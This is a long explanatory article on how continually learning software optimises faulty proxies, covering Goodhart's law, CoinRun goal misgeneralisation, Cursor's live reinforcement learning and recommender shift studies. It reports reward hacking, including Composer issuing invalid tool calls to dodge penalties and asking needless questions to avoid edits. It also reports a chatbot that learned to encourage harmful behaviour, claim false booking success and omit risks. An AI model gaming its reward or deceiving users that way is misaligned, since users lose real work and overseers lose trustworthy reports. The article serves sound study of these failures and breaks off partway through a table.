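# Software that keeps learning from the wrong signals, and how to set limits on its outcomes

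## How software that keeps learning comes to pursue the wrong thing

An adaptive system is software that keeps changing its behaviour after release in response to data it gathers in use. Examples include a video site that reorders its recommendations according to what people watched yesterday, a mail filter that relearns what spam looks like whenever users flag a message, and an assistant that writes notes on past conversations and consults them in later ones. Most software changes its behaviour only when a programmer modifies it.

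People build adaptive systems because conditions change faster than programmers can keep up with, and because real use yields more data than any laboratory could. But such a system needs a recorded quantity to tell better behaviour from worse, and computers can rarely record the intended goal easily. The intended goal is what the people responsible want the system to achieve. The system usually optimises a proxy instead, which is a measurable quantity that stands in for that goal. When the two diverge, the system can steadily improve on the proxy while doing its job worse.

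### The learning loop

Take a company that lets an automated assistant answer its customers' support tickets. The company wants the assistant to solve problems. The assistant's learning runs in a circle:

1. The assistant acts. A ticket comes in and the assistant replies according to its current policy, which is the rule, learned or written, by which a system chooses what to do.
2. The surrounding software records the ticket, the reply and what followed, such as whether the customer wrote back.
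3. A script turns each record into a signal, the data from which the system computes how well it did. It might write 1 if the ticket is still closed after a day and 0 if the customer has reopened it.
4. A learning algorithm updates the policy so that the kinds of reply that earned 1s become more frequent.
5. The company, or an automatic process acting for it, releases the new policy to live customers.
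6. The assistant acts again, and the next batch of records describes the new policy's behaviour.

Engineers call this online learning, which means updating a system repeatedly with data that arrives while it is in use. People decide what counts as success at step 3, often just once, when somebody writes the script. Step 6 lets a small error grow, because a slight preference in one round shapes the data from which the next round learns. If a model learns only once from a fixed set of data, any error it has stays the same size.

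### What the update can change

In many systems the update changes model weights, the numbers inside a neural network that determine its output. In a recommender it may change only the order in which items appear. An assistant with stored memory can behave differently over time even if its operator freezes the weights, because the notes it reads before answering change.

The update can also change which pieces of code make up the program. *Losing Control* (Porter and Rodrigues Filho, 2016) describes an early example, a web server (the program that sends files to browsers) that assembled itself while running. Its interchangeable parts included different ways of handling many clients at once, with or without compression or a cache, which keeps recent files in memory. The parts could be combined in 42 ways. The learning module tried each combination on live traffic for ten seconds and recorded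 the average response time. It then used the fastest combination for that kind of traffic, and searched again when unfamiliar traffic arrived or responses slowed.

The system worked, but a full search took 420 seconds, during which the slow assemblies also served clients. For repeated requests for small text files, caching without compression performed better than caching with compression, and the reverse was true for image files. When text requests returned after a period of image requests, the server switched straight back to the assembly it had stored for them. A related system, described in *REX* (Porter, Grieves and colleagues, 2016), reduced the searching by sharing what it learned about one component across every assembly that contained it. That system started without even the information that it was building a web server.

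People had still decided what "better" meant. GCN (2016), a trade publication on government computing, reported that human coders had to specify the program's goal and what counted as success, and that the main criterion so far was narrowly defined performance. Porter told GCN that his team had read the source code the system chose and found it the best option every time. *Losing Control* takes the goal, written G, as given and leaves how to define it out of scope. An extended version of that paper, *Defining Emergent Software using Continuous Self-Assembly, Perception and Learning* (Rodrigues Filho and Porter, 2016), also assumes that automated tests confirm that each assembly works before it goes live.

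The Lancaster results are therefore good evidence that software can find a good design for a given score, but they don't show whether the score is the right one. Choosing a score is also easier for a web server than for many other systems, because if the server demonstrably delivers the right files, its owner mostly wants it to deliver them quickly. Porter mentioned harder aims to GCN, such as saving energy by packing more work onto fewer machines, which can slow the replies.

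Two difficulties showed up even in this simple setting. Rodrigues Filho and Porter describe "perception errors", where performance drops with no change in the recorded data, because the software does not record the cause. The choice of components can also alter the traffic the server receives, since a faster assembly handles more requests in the same ten seconds.

### Two senses of "unsupervised"

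Porter and Rodrigues Filho describe their method as "unsupervised online learning, with no human input". In machine learning, "unsupervised" usually means learning without labels, as when an algorithm sorts customers into groups without being told what the groups are. The Lancaster server learned without a person's help, but it does not quite fit the usual meaning of "unsupervised" because it received a score after every trial. In a later paper, *Distributed Emergent Software*, they list "a reward signal" first among such a system's inputs.

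Here "unsupervised" has that second meaning: the system runs without people checking what it learns. A mail filter that retrains every night on users' spam reports has plenty of labels, and a textbook would class it as supervised learning. If nobody looks at the result, it is unsupervised in the sense that matters here. Conversely, an analyst who reads through every machine-made customer grouping before anyone acts on it is supervising an unsupervised algorithm. (Some systems write their own labels, which is self-training and brings troubles of its own.)

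### A faulty proxy, or the wrong lesson from a sound signal

When nobody is checking, a learner can go wrong because its proxy is faulty. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) distinguish the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (what the designer writes down for the machine) and the revealed specification (what the system does). One of their examples is an Amazon tool for rating job applicants' résumés from one to five stars. It learned from the résumés of people the company had already hired, so similarity to past hires became its proxy for a strong candidate, and it marked down résumés containing words such as "women's". The learning algorithm worked correctly, but the design specification already failed to match the ideal specification before any learning took place.

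A system can also learn the wrong thing from a good signal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives that name to cases in which a system trained on correct feedback competently pursues an unintended goal once conditions change. "Goal" here describes behaviour, and the system need not represent a goal internally or want anything. It must still act competently, so the definition excludes a game-playing agent that just gets stuck in a corner when someone turns its picture upside down.

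The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent by reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour to collect more reward. The coin was worth 10 points and everything else 0. This reward matched the intended goal, but in every training level the coin was at the far right. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent ran skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored it. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward throughout training, and going right appears to have been easier to learn.

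A raw success rate can hide the fact that an agent has learned to pursue the wrong thing. In *CoinRun* (2023), a replication named after the game, the standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, which might pass for partial success. But a crude script that only moved or jumped right got it in 55.50%, since the coin often lay in its path. The replication attributes the small difference to the agent's skill at avoiding lava and monsters, which is plausible. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, but applying this remedy requires knowing which two things the training data failed to tell apart.

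Both experiments trained the agent first and tested it afterwards. An adaptive system has no such division, so Shah and colleagues built a small world to study an agent that never stops learning. The agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left. At first it was so unskilled that getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Later it could chop trees faster than they grew back. In most copies of the world it felled every tree, then went a long time with almost no reward before it learned to spare trees when few remained. When the experimenters set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent still felled every tree, and the trees could not grow back.

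In practice, the two problems differ in how they affect the score. Under goal misgeneralisation, the score drops once conditions change, because the system earns no points for the coins it misses. Further learning from the same signal can then correct the behaviour, provided the damage is reversible. With a faulty proxy, the score keeps rising and further learning makes the behaviour worse.

### Goodhart's law

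A faulty proxy often looks fine at first and fails later, a pattern usually called Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular form in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) stresses that the regularity may be genuine and still depend on the institutions in place while people were collecting the data.

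Why should optimising the measure break it? El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, start from a very plain model:

M = G + ξ

M is the measure, G is the true goal, and ξ is the discrepancy between them. The options with the highest M have a high G, a high ξ, or both. Over the whole range of options, the discrepancy may be small compared with the differences in G, so M is a good guide. Among the options with the highest M, however, its reliability depends on whether extreme values are more likely to come from G or from ξ.

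If the discrepancy between measure and goal follows a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare, the correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers fades extremely slowly. If the goal has a ceiling and the discrepancy has a somewhat longer (exponential) tail, the goal levels off while the measure keeps rising. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the weak form of Goodhart's law. In the strong form, which appears when the discrepancy produces extreme values more often than the goal does, the correlation among top scorers turns negative and pushing the measure higher does harm. For long-tailed discrepancies, they suggest as a rule of thumb that the share of options selected should be no smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between measure and goal. With a correlation of 0.9, the smallest safe selection is roughly the top half. With 0.99 it is the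 top 14%, and safely selecting only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

Those results assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. This is often untrue, because the behaviour that inflates a measure may also damage the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption. It also treats correlation as only a first check, to be followed by examining what happens to the goal itself.

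*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains the problem geometrically. It represents everything a system could do as a region of space, and the proxy and the true reward as two arrows pointing in somewhat different directions. Moving along the proxy's arrow from the middle of the region usually increases both. Eventually the system reaches the edge of what is possible and has to turn along it. If the angles are unfavourable, the new direction still increases the proxy but reduces the true reward. A system that optimises harder reaches more edges where this can happen.

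The people who choose a proxy have usually checked it against behaviour they have already seen, but optimisation leads to new behaviour. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are longer, but if software is rewarded for length, its answers get longer without becoming more informative.

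### A support assistant that learns to reassure

Businesses had this problem long before they had learning software. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) mentions software organisations that try to close as many tickets as they can at the expense of the reliability of their systems. The support assistant can make the same mistake automatically.

Suppose the software can either fix a customer's problem by finding and correcting the cause, or reassure the customer that the problem is being handled and should soon clear up. The company scores it on tickets that customers don't reopen within a day. The figures in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

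| Policy | Unreopened after a day, per 100 tickets | Solved after a month, per 100 tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Fix every ticket | 70 | 68 |
| Fix half, reassure half | 77.5 | 49 |
| Reassure on every ticket | 85 | 30 |

Reassured customers wait, so few of them reopen a ticket within a day. A month later most of them still have the problem.

Before it starts learning, the assistant tries to fix every problem. A manager who sees that 70 tickets were not reopened and 68 were solved reasonably concludes that the first count is a good stand-in for the second. If the assistant reassures customers instead, 85 tickets are not reopened but only 30 are solved. No existing ticket could have revealed this gap of 55, because nobody was reassuring customers when those tickets were handled.

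To compare its options, the learner tries reassurance on a few tickets. These score 0.85 on average, against 0.70 for fixing, so it reassures more often. If s is the share of tickets that get reassurance, the score per 100 tickets is 70 + 15s and the number solved is 68 − 38s. Any increase in s raises the score, so the learner keeps shifting until every ticket gets reassurance. (A learner that sets aside a few tickets for continued experiment would stop just short of this.) The score per 100 tickets has then risen from 70 to 85, while the number solved has fallen from 68 to 30.

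The learner compared two averages and picked the larger, which required neither a bug nor an intention to deceive. Timing made the problem worse. The score arrives after a day and the real outcome after a month, so an assistant that updates daily has made about thirty updates before the first reassured customers show up as unsolved cases. A constraint on the number of solved cases could stop the decline only if someone is counting those cases.

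Scoring the assistant on cases solved after a month would remove this fault but not prevent the kind seen in CoinRun. If nearly all the tickets during the learning period came from customers who had locked themselves out, sending a password link might earn full marks, and the assistant might keep sending links when billing questions arrived. The company would then see the monthly count fall, whereas its chart goes up when the signal is unreopened tickets.

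## Choosing the signal the system learns from

The company with the support assistant could have rejected its one-day score before training began by working out what the assistant would score if it reassured everyone. Five questions reveal most faults of this kind while they are still easy to fix.

### Five questions about a candidate signal

1. What does the signal record? Write down the logged event itself, such as "the customer did not reopen the ticket within 24 hours", and leave out what it is supposed to mean. Then list the ways the event can come about. A ticket may stay closed because the problem is solved, because the customer is still waiting, or because the customer gave up and phoned instead.
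2. Whose behaviour does it record? The people who produce the data are often not the only ones the system affects. A programmer accepts or deletes an assistant's code, but strangers may run that code for years, and their troubles never appear in the editor's logs.
3. How long does it wait? Compare the wait with the time a harm takes to appear. Anything that goes wrong after the cut-off counts as a success.
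4. Which cases does it omit? Logs lose crashes, timeouts, abandoned sessions and records that the software cannot read. If cases drop out at random, the learner merely has less data. If the system's own behaviour decides which cases drop out, the system can raise its score by losing its failures.
5. What happens to the signal when the system does nothing? Work out the score of a policy that always stays silent, refuses, asks a question or hands the case to somebody else. If that beats an honest attempt at a hard case, training will steer the system away from hard cases.

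The one-day ticket score fails on the first and third questions. It probably also fails on the fifth, since a ticket that the assistant closes without doing anything may stay closed.

A good score for doing nothing can also be deliberate. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has a model called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Too many wrong suggestions are a distraction, so the engineers wanted the model to keep quiet unless the chance of acceptance was high enough. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion earns on average

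0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which beats the zero for silence only when p is above 25%. The engineers chose the threshold and set the rewards to match. Had they rewarded the acceptance rate alone, the best policy would have been to show only the few safest suggestions.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative and the two models handled similar requests, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

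How a system records a user's silence needs the same care. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Tab's learning loop. Its plugin records a rejection if the user edits something else or has not pressed the Tab key within ten seconds. A programmer who is still reading the suggestion after ten seconds, or who has stepped away, therefore counts as having rejected it. Long suggestions take longer to read, so a system that learns this way might drift towards short ones for that reason alone.

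### Ratings, traces, outcomes and experts

Most candidate signals belong to one of four kinds.

| Signal | Cost per case | Delay | How a system can raise it without doing its job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit ratings, such as stars or thumbs | Low, but many users never rate | Seconds to minutes | Flattery, a confident tone, neat formatting |
| Behavioural traces, such as clicks or accepted edits | Almost nothing | Seconds to days | Producing the same trace by another route, as reassurance does |
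| Delayed outcomes, such as a problem still solved after a month | Moderate, because somebody must follow up | Weeks to years | Taking on only easy cases, or pushing harm past the cut-off |
| Expert review | High | Hours to weeks | Work that looks right in the time the reviewer has |

Ratings measure how a reply strikes the person reading it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that models trained on human preferences learn whatever reliably won approval, including an authoritative tone. In 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals for an update of its GPT-4o model, then had to withdraw the update because it was too flattering.

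Behavioural traces are attractive because they cost little to collect. Tab alone handles over 400 million requests a day, and no company could pay people to label that many. But a trace records only what users did, and they may have done it for reasons the designers never thought of.

Delayed outcomes are usually closest to the intended goal. Besides arriving late, as with the support tickets, they are hard to attribute to a particular version of the system. A system that updates every five hours may go through 144 versions in a month.

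Expert review is too expensive for every case, so developers often substitute an AI judge or an automatic check such as a software test. Wang and colleagues note that a model trained against an AI judge can exploit the judge's blind spots, and that a check on the final answer gives full credit to a correct guess with invented reasoning.

Most adaptive systems should learn from a signal that is quick and easy to collect, alongside a small audit sample. This is a set of cases that people check against the intended goal, using expert judgement or delayed outcomes. They keep these cases out of the data the system learns from, because if the audit results fed into the reward, the system would start optimising them too.

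### Composer, a coding model trained on its users

Cursor also makes Composer, a larger model that edits code and runs commands on request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains it on live use. The company's account includes no outside check of the results.

Developers mostly train coding models in simulated environments, which imitate a computer well but its user poorly. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, said that a model can also sometimes distinguish a fake environment from a real one, and that it then tries tricks it would not use in production. Live training avoids both problems because it takes place while real people use the model for their work.

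Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) from users' sessions with the current version. Software turns the users' responses into rewards, and training adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor then runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to check whether it has become worse in some unexpected way. If the results are good, Cursor releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, so users may get several new versions in a day.

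Speed matters because the data should come from the version the company is training. Jackson and colleagues report that the reward is noisy and needs large batches even with data from that version. Data from older versions would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor compared versions in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users over the same period. With Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the time users wait, fell by 10.3%. (Composer 2 came out in March 2026 and Composer 2.5 later, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.)

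These gains are modest, and the account gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures resemble the user responses that the model learns from, so they are weak evidence about anything the reward doesn't measure. If Cursor counts surviving edits as a share of all edits, a model could improve the figure by attempting only safe edits.

### Two loopholes in the reward

To read a file or run a command, Composer issues a tool call, a structured request that the surrounding software carries out. Cursor originally discarded every example with an invalid tool call. Composer began to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided a negative reward.

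Discarding cases with broken tool calls can inflate a score, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a model gets 80 easy tasks, of which it completes 90%, and 20 hard ones, of which it completes 20%. If it attempts them all, it completes 72 + 4 = 76 and scores 76%. If it breaks its tool call on every hard task and the software discards those cases, it completes 72 of the remaining 80 and scores 90%. Its score is 14 points higher, but users have four fewer finished tasks.

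The model can learn to evade the penalty without understanding how the data pipeline works. When a genuine attempt at a hard task earns a negative reward, that attempt becomes less likely next time and every alternative becomes more likely, including a malformed call that carries no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting malformed calls as negative examples. In the invented case, that change brings the evasive policy down to 72 out of 100, below the 76 for trying everything.

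The second loophole was that Composer could avoid a penalty for bad code by replying with only a question, because part of its reward came from the edits it made. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wanted some of this, because a model should ask when a request is ambiguous. But a quirk in the reward function meant that the incentive to hold back never reversed, and without intervention the rate of edits fell steeply. Tab's reward also gave zero for inaction, but there the engineers had worked out in advance when inaction should stop being the better option.

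The engineers noticed the falling edit rate through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise it. They do not give the new formula or explain how they discovered the broken tool calls.

### Whether real users make cheating easier to catch

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since any step between the user's action and the reward can have a flaw. But they argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation simply gets a higher score, whereas people with work to do are less forgiving, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". They also argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model.

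That last claim is true by definition, so it doesn't settle whether the reward captures what users want. The rest of the argument holds only for harms that users notice and react to before the signal's cut-off, in a way the software records. The software must also keep that record and count it against the model.

Both of Cursor's examples failed somewhere along that path. Users presumably saw tasks fail after broken tool calls, but the company was discarding those records. It kept the records of needless questions, but the reward didn't discourage the model from asking them. Cursor's account explains how the company discovered only one of these problems, which it noticed by monitoring the edit rate rather than from the reward.

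Other harms never reach the data. Composer's users generally respond within an hour of an edit, but a security hole may go unnoticed for months. Until someone finds it, the faulty edit stays in the code and looks like a success. Cursor expects feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but "crisper", because users will judge a finished piece of work. This should help with faults visible in the finished work, but it won't reveal the security hole any sooner.

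Users also report problems that the reward doesn't cover. In *Extreme fluctuations in Composer 2 performance* (2026), a complaint posted on Cursor's forum in late April, a user objected to "cheap duct-tape fixes" and wanted the model to behave the same from day to day. The user suspected the five-hourly updates but admitted to not knowing the cause. A single unverified complaint is no evidence against the updates, but it shows how hard such a harm is to trace. A patch that hides an error may well stay in the code, and updates every five hours can produce more than thirty versions in a week.

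Developers can also detect reward hacking in simulated training, without live users to complain. According to Pulse 2.0's *Cursor*, a news report on Composer 2.5, the company found it in artificial training tasks too.

### When learning does no better than chance

Cursor's engineers could see that edits were falling. *When proxy-driven learning is no better than random* (Zobel, Vázquez-Abad and Lin, 2022) studies cases in which the system's own figures look excellent throughout. It analyses and simulates a film recommender that offers one person lists of 20 films from 100 categories and treats each click as a sign of liking. The recommender works well when clicks do indicate liking. In one simulation, it reached an average of 14.95 liked films per list within 1,000 rounds, when the best possible average was 15.

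The software then gets a different user, who likes only one category, doesn't know what it is called, and clicks down each list until a film suits. Every film above the right one also gets a click, so the software rates those categories as perfect. It lists films by category number and breaks ties in the same order, so if the user's favourite is category 90, lower-numbered categories with equally perfect ratings gradually push it off the list. The software's estimate of satisfaction approaches 20 out of 20 while true satisfaction falls towards zero. Lists picked at random would have included the right category one time in five.

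This collapse depends on the fixed order. If the software shuffles tied categories, the favourite eventually appears and stays, as Zobel and colleagues acknowledge. They also claim that the recommender does worse than random for a user who likes four categories to different degrees, but by their own numbers it does better. It ends up offering that user an average of 0.88 liked films per list, while random lists would offer about 0.59.

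In another scenario, clicks reliably show which films the user likes, but the software lacks the category that matters. The user wants films from Spain, Mexico or Colombia, and the software classifies films only by genre. Half the films in each genre suit this user. Each click raises the genre's rating, so the software shows more of that genre. But it never repeats a film the user has watched, so it uses up the suitable films fastest in the genres it rates highest. It did worse than choosing genres at random. In a variant with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, where the software replaced every film it had shown, learning still brought no lasting advantage.

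These cases are deliberately difficult because the simulated genres contained no information about what the user wanted. Real tastes usually have some connection with recorded features, and many recommenders also use other users' choices. The simulations therefore show that the failure can happen, but not how often it does.

The finding on detection is more broadly useful. An automatic check that reads the same clicks will repeat the same mistake, and even a comparison with random lists won't help if clicks decide the winner. The operator needs information from elsewhere, for instance by asking a sample of users whether they found what they wanted. (What people want may itself change under the system's influence, which is a separate difficulty.)

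### Repairing a faulty reward

Once people know that a reward is faulty, they usually edit it by hand, retrain the system and look again, as Cursor did. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate that cycle. Their method keeps the original proxy and adds a learned correction, g:

corrected reward = proxy reward + g

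Here g is a neural network that gives a number for each step the system takes. One round of repair goes as follows:

1. Train a policy on the current reward, which in the first round is the uncorrected proxy.
2. Record some runs of that policy and some of a reference policy, meaning known, tolerable behaviour from which to measure departures. An earlier version of the system can serve.
3. Ask a judge which run in each pair is better.
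4. Adjust g so that the corrected reward ranks the pairs as the judge did, and begin again.

The method allows for an inconsistent judge. It assumes that the judge prefers the run with the higher total reward with probability 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the difference between the two runs' total rewards. When the totals are close, the judge is almost as likely to prefer the worse run.

When the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, g could either raise the reward of the better run or lower that of the worse one. The method favours lowering, because most known reward hacks come from proxies that reward something too much. Raising the better run's reward could also stop the learner from exploring, because that run usually comes from the reference policy in early rounds, and a learner that gets extra reward for those steps tends to copy them. When the proxy ranks a pair the same way as the judge, the method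 keeps g close to zero.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks with proxies that fail. In one, the proxy was average traffic speed, and self-driving cars learned to block a slip road so nobody else could join the motorway. In another, software gave insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the proxy prioritized low treatment costs. The other two tasks involved pandemic lockdown rules and a toy garden where a sprinkler made dry tomatoes look watered.

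Policies trained on the repaired rewards beat the reference policy in all four tasks. The alternatives tested included learning a reward from scratch and correcting the proxy by other means. Over nine repetitions, the method significantly outperformed each alternative at some stage in every task except traffic, and no alternative significantly outperformed it once the comparisons had begun.

Software judged the runs instead of people, generating preferences from the true reward. This is normal in this kind of research, but a real operator doesn't have the true reward. It also hides how much judging people would have to do. Each round took 361 comparisons in the traffic and garden tasks, 1,521 in the glucose task and 6,241 in the lockdown task, with every comparison covering two complete simulated runs. In the garden task, the method coped with slightly noisier judgments but did worse when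 the noise doubled, so that a pair the judge had ranked correctly 90% of the time was ranked correctly only 75% of the time. It also failed to reach near-optimal behaviour in that task when it started from a random reward, so the proxy has to contain some useful information to begin with.

A repair can also stop too early. The comparisons always involve the reference policy, so once the trained policy beats it, the judge may no longer disagree with the reward, even if much better behaviour is possible.

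The most important test for adaptive systems came after the repair, when the researchers trained new policies on the finished rewards for longer than during the repair rounds. Performance held up in the traffic task and improved in the lockdown task. In the glucose task, the new policies did nearly as well as possible at first but deteriorated as training continued, presumably because longer training produced behaviour that the earlier comparisons didn't include. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest training a new policy for only as many steps as the repair used. The operator of a system that never stops learning can't do that and would have to keep collecting new comparisons.

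## Testing whether the system can change its own inputs

New comparisons keep a reward up to date only if the people who supply them still judge independently of the system. Software in use may already have changed what those people want or believe. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named the general problem auto-induced distributional shift, which is a change in a system's future inputs caused by its own outputs.

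A news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. Inflammatory articles may drive moderate readers away, leaving an audience with more uniform tastes. A reader who keeps seeing one kind of story may also become more interested in it. Either way, accuracy rises, though the recommender is no better at predicting the tastes its readers arrived with.

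A system may also be meant to cause such shifts. If software that warns drivers of collisions works well, its later data will contain fewer collisions. Problems arise when a system improves its score in a way its makers didn't intend, because the score looks the same either way.

### A test with two numbers

Krueger and colleagues distinguish between whether an incentive exists and whether a learner responds to it. An incentive to influence users exists whenever influencing them would raise the learner's score, and it is hidden if the learner behaves as though it weren't there. Watching a full-sized recommender can't settle whether it would respond to the incentive, because a system that leaves its users alone may merely lack the data or capacity to influence them. The researchers therefore built environments so small that any learner able to respond to the incentive should visibly do so.

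In the simplest test, the learner predicts two random numbers, A and B, at every step. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0 if the learner doesn't influence them. The penalty is the sum of the squared errors. If both numbers have a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean), predicting 0 for both gives an average penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 per step.

The world also contains a bait. If the learner predicts more than 0.5 for B, A will be exactly 0 at the next step, so the learner can predict it with no loss. A prediction just above 0.5 raises the average loss on B to 1 + 0.5² = 1.25, which is 0.25 more than the loss from an honest prediction.

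| Strategy | Cost of the first step | Cost of each later step |
|---|---|---|
| Predict 0 for both | 2 | 2 |
| Predict 0 for A and just above 0.5 for B | 2.25 | 1.25 |

The second strategy is ahead by the end of step two. It also makes the prediction of B permanently worse, so an observer can tell if the learner has adopted it.

An ordinary learner passes this test. It uses gradient descent, which adjusts each prediction in the direction that would have reduced the error just made. For B, that direction is on average always towards 0. The variance of A at this step depends on the previous prediction of B, so the adjustment never accounts for how the current prediction of B could reduce later error on A.

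### Why an outer training loop failed

The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, a common way of tuning a learner's settings. This method runs many copies of the learner in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-scoring fifth with duplicates of the best-scoring fifth and randomly alters settings such as the learning rate. Each copy still learns by gradient descent in an inner loop, while an outer loop selects among the copies.

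If random noise leads one copy to predict 0.6 for B, its error on A disappears at the next step. If the outer loop compares scores at that point, the copy's score is unusually good, so the loop duplicates it. Failures became more common with larger populations, which are more likely to contain such a copy, and with shorter intervals, which give the outer loop more chances to select it.

In a second test, a reinforcement learning agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earned half a point more than cooperating on the current step but reduced the next step's reward by a full point. The experimenters set the agent to maximise only immediate reward, so the intended behaviour was to always defect. Cooperation was the warning sign, because the agent would be giving up reward now to get better conditions later. Agents without an outer loop defected, but agents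 with one often learned to cooperate.

The outer loop looks further ahead than the inner one, but this doesn't seem to fully explain the failures, because agents failed even when the outer loop acted after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop was also picking up a correlation. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago, so it is receiving the benefits of that earlier cooperation, and the outer loop credits them to the agent's present policy. In support of this, they found that a simple learner with no outer loop could make the same mistake by averaging the rewards that followed each action. It got stuck cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, but only with carefully arranged starting conditions. Without them, it always learned to defect.

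Few companies run population-based training on live users, but an A/B test like Cursor's is somewhat similar. If the test runs for a month and the company keeps the version with the best figures, those figures reflect any changes each version caused in its users. A shorter test leaves users less time to change. A test for auto-induced shift should therefore cover everything that selects between versions, including the managers who use the results to choose one.

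For the support assistant, engineers could simulate customers who, after being reassured a few times, conclude that complaining is useless and stop reopening tickets. They would run the full update process twice, once with that effect and once without it. If the assistant reassures more often with the effect, the updates are reinforcing reassurance because it discourages customers from reopening tickets. Passing this test would be weaker evidence than failing it, since real customers may be influenced in ways that nobody thought to simulate.

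### Swapping environments, and where it stopped working

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so the next learner to arrive gets the benefit of any sacrifice it made. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary learners, except with small populations and short intervals, where agents still cooperated as much as 20% of the time.

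It did not work in their simulated news recommender, which had ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article always increased that user type's interest in similar articles, and users returned more often when the top article interested them. The system therefore influenced users by design, and the experiment tested whether an outer loop would increase that influence. Over 20 runs, population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, changed the audience and its interests faster, and changed the interests more overall. By the end, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user.

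The extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that level, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training, so a check on an early, weak version could have been falsely reassuring. The findings also held only in settings where the mix of users changed faster than individual interests did.

Context swapping made no significant difference to the rate or extent of the shift here, and it hampered learning when there was no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuited to this setting because the copies of the environment diverge, so the best behaviour in one may be wrong in another. Real groups of users would also diverge.

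Designers can also predict a recommender's influence before releasing it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) uses a model of users, trained on past interactions, to estimate how a new recommender would change their preferences. Designers then define a range of "safe shifts", such as the way tastes would drift without the recommender, and penalise departures from it. The method worked in simulation. On a real platform, the past interactions come from users whom earlier recommenders have already influenced, so designers still have to estimate how those users would have behaved without a recommender.

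A recommender can also harm people without changing them, by learning to exploit their irrationalities. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) simulates a recommender designed to get a user to watch a video to the end. Some features of a video appeal to the user's preferences, and others, such as cliffhangers, exploit irrationalities. A recommender with full information about the user succeeded about 77% of the time and left the user worse off than if they had done something else. One that always chose the video the user would most enjoy succeeded about 46% of the time and left the user better off. The size of the harm depends on values the researchers assigned, but recommenders that started with less information became more exploitative as they learned.

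### Training a chatbot on simulated approval

Chatbots have more ways to influence people because they can write a different reply for each user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model whose developer had already trained it to avoid harmful replies. In each round, another language model played the users and gave some of the current model's replies a thumbs-up and others a thumbs-down. Training on these ratings produced the next round's model.

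| Setting | Situation | What tended to earn approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user describes a temptation, such as drug use | Support for giving in | To encourage the harmful behaviour |
| Booking help | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error | No mention of the failure | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on an action | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
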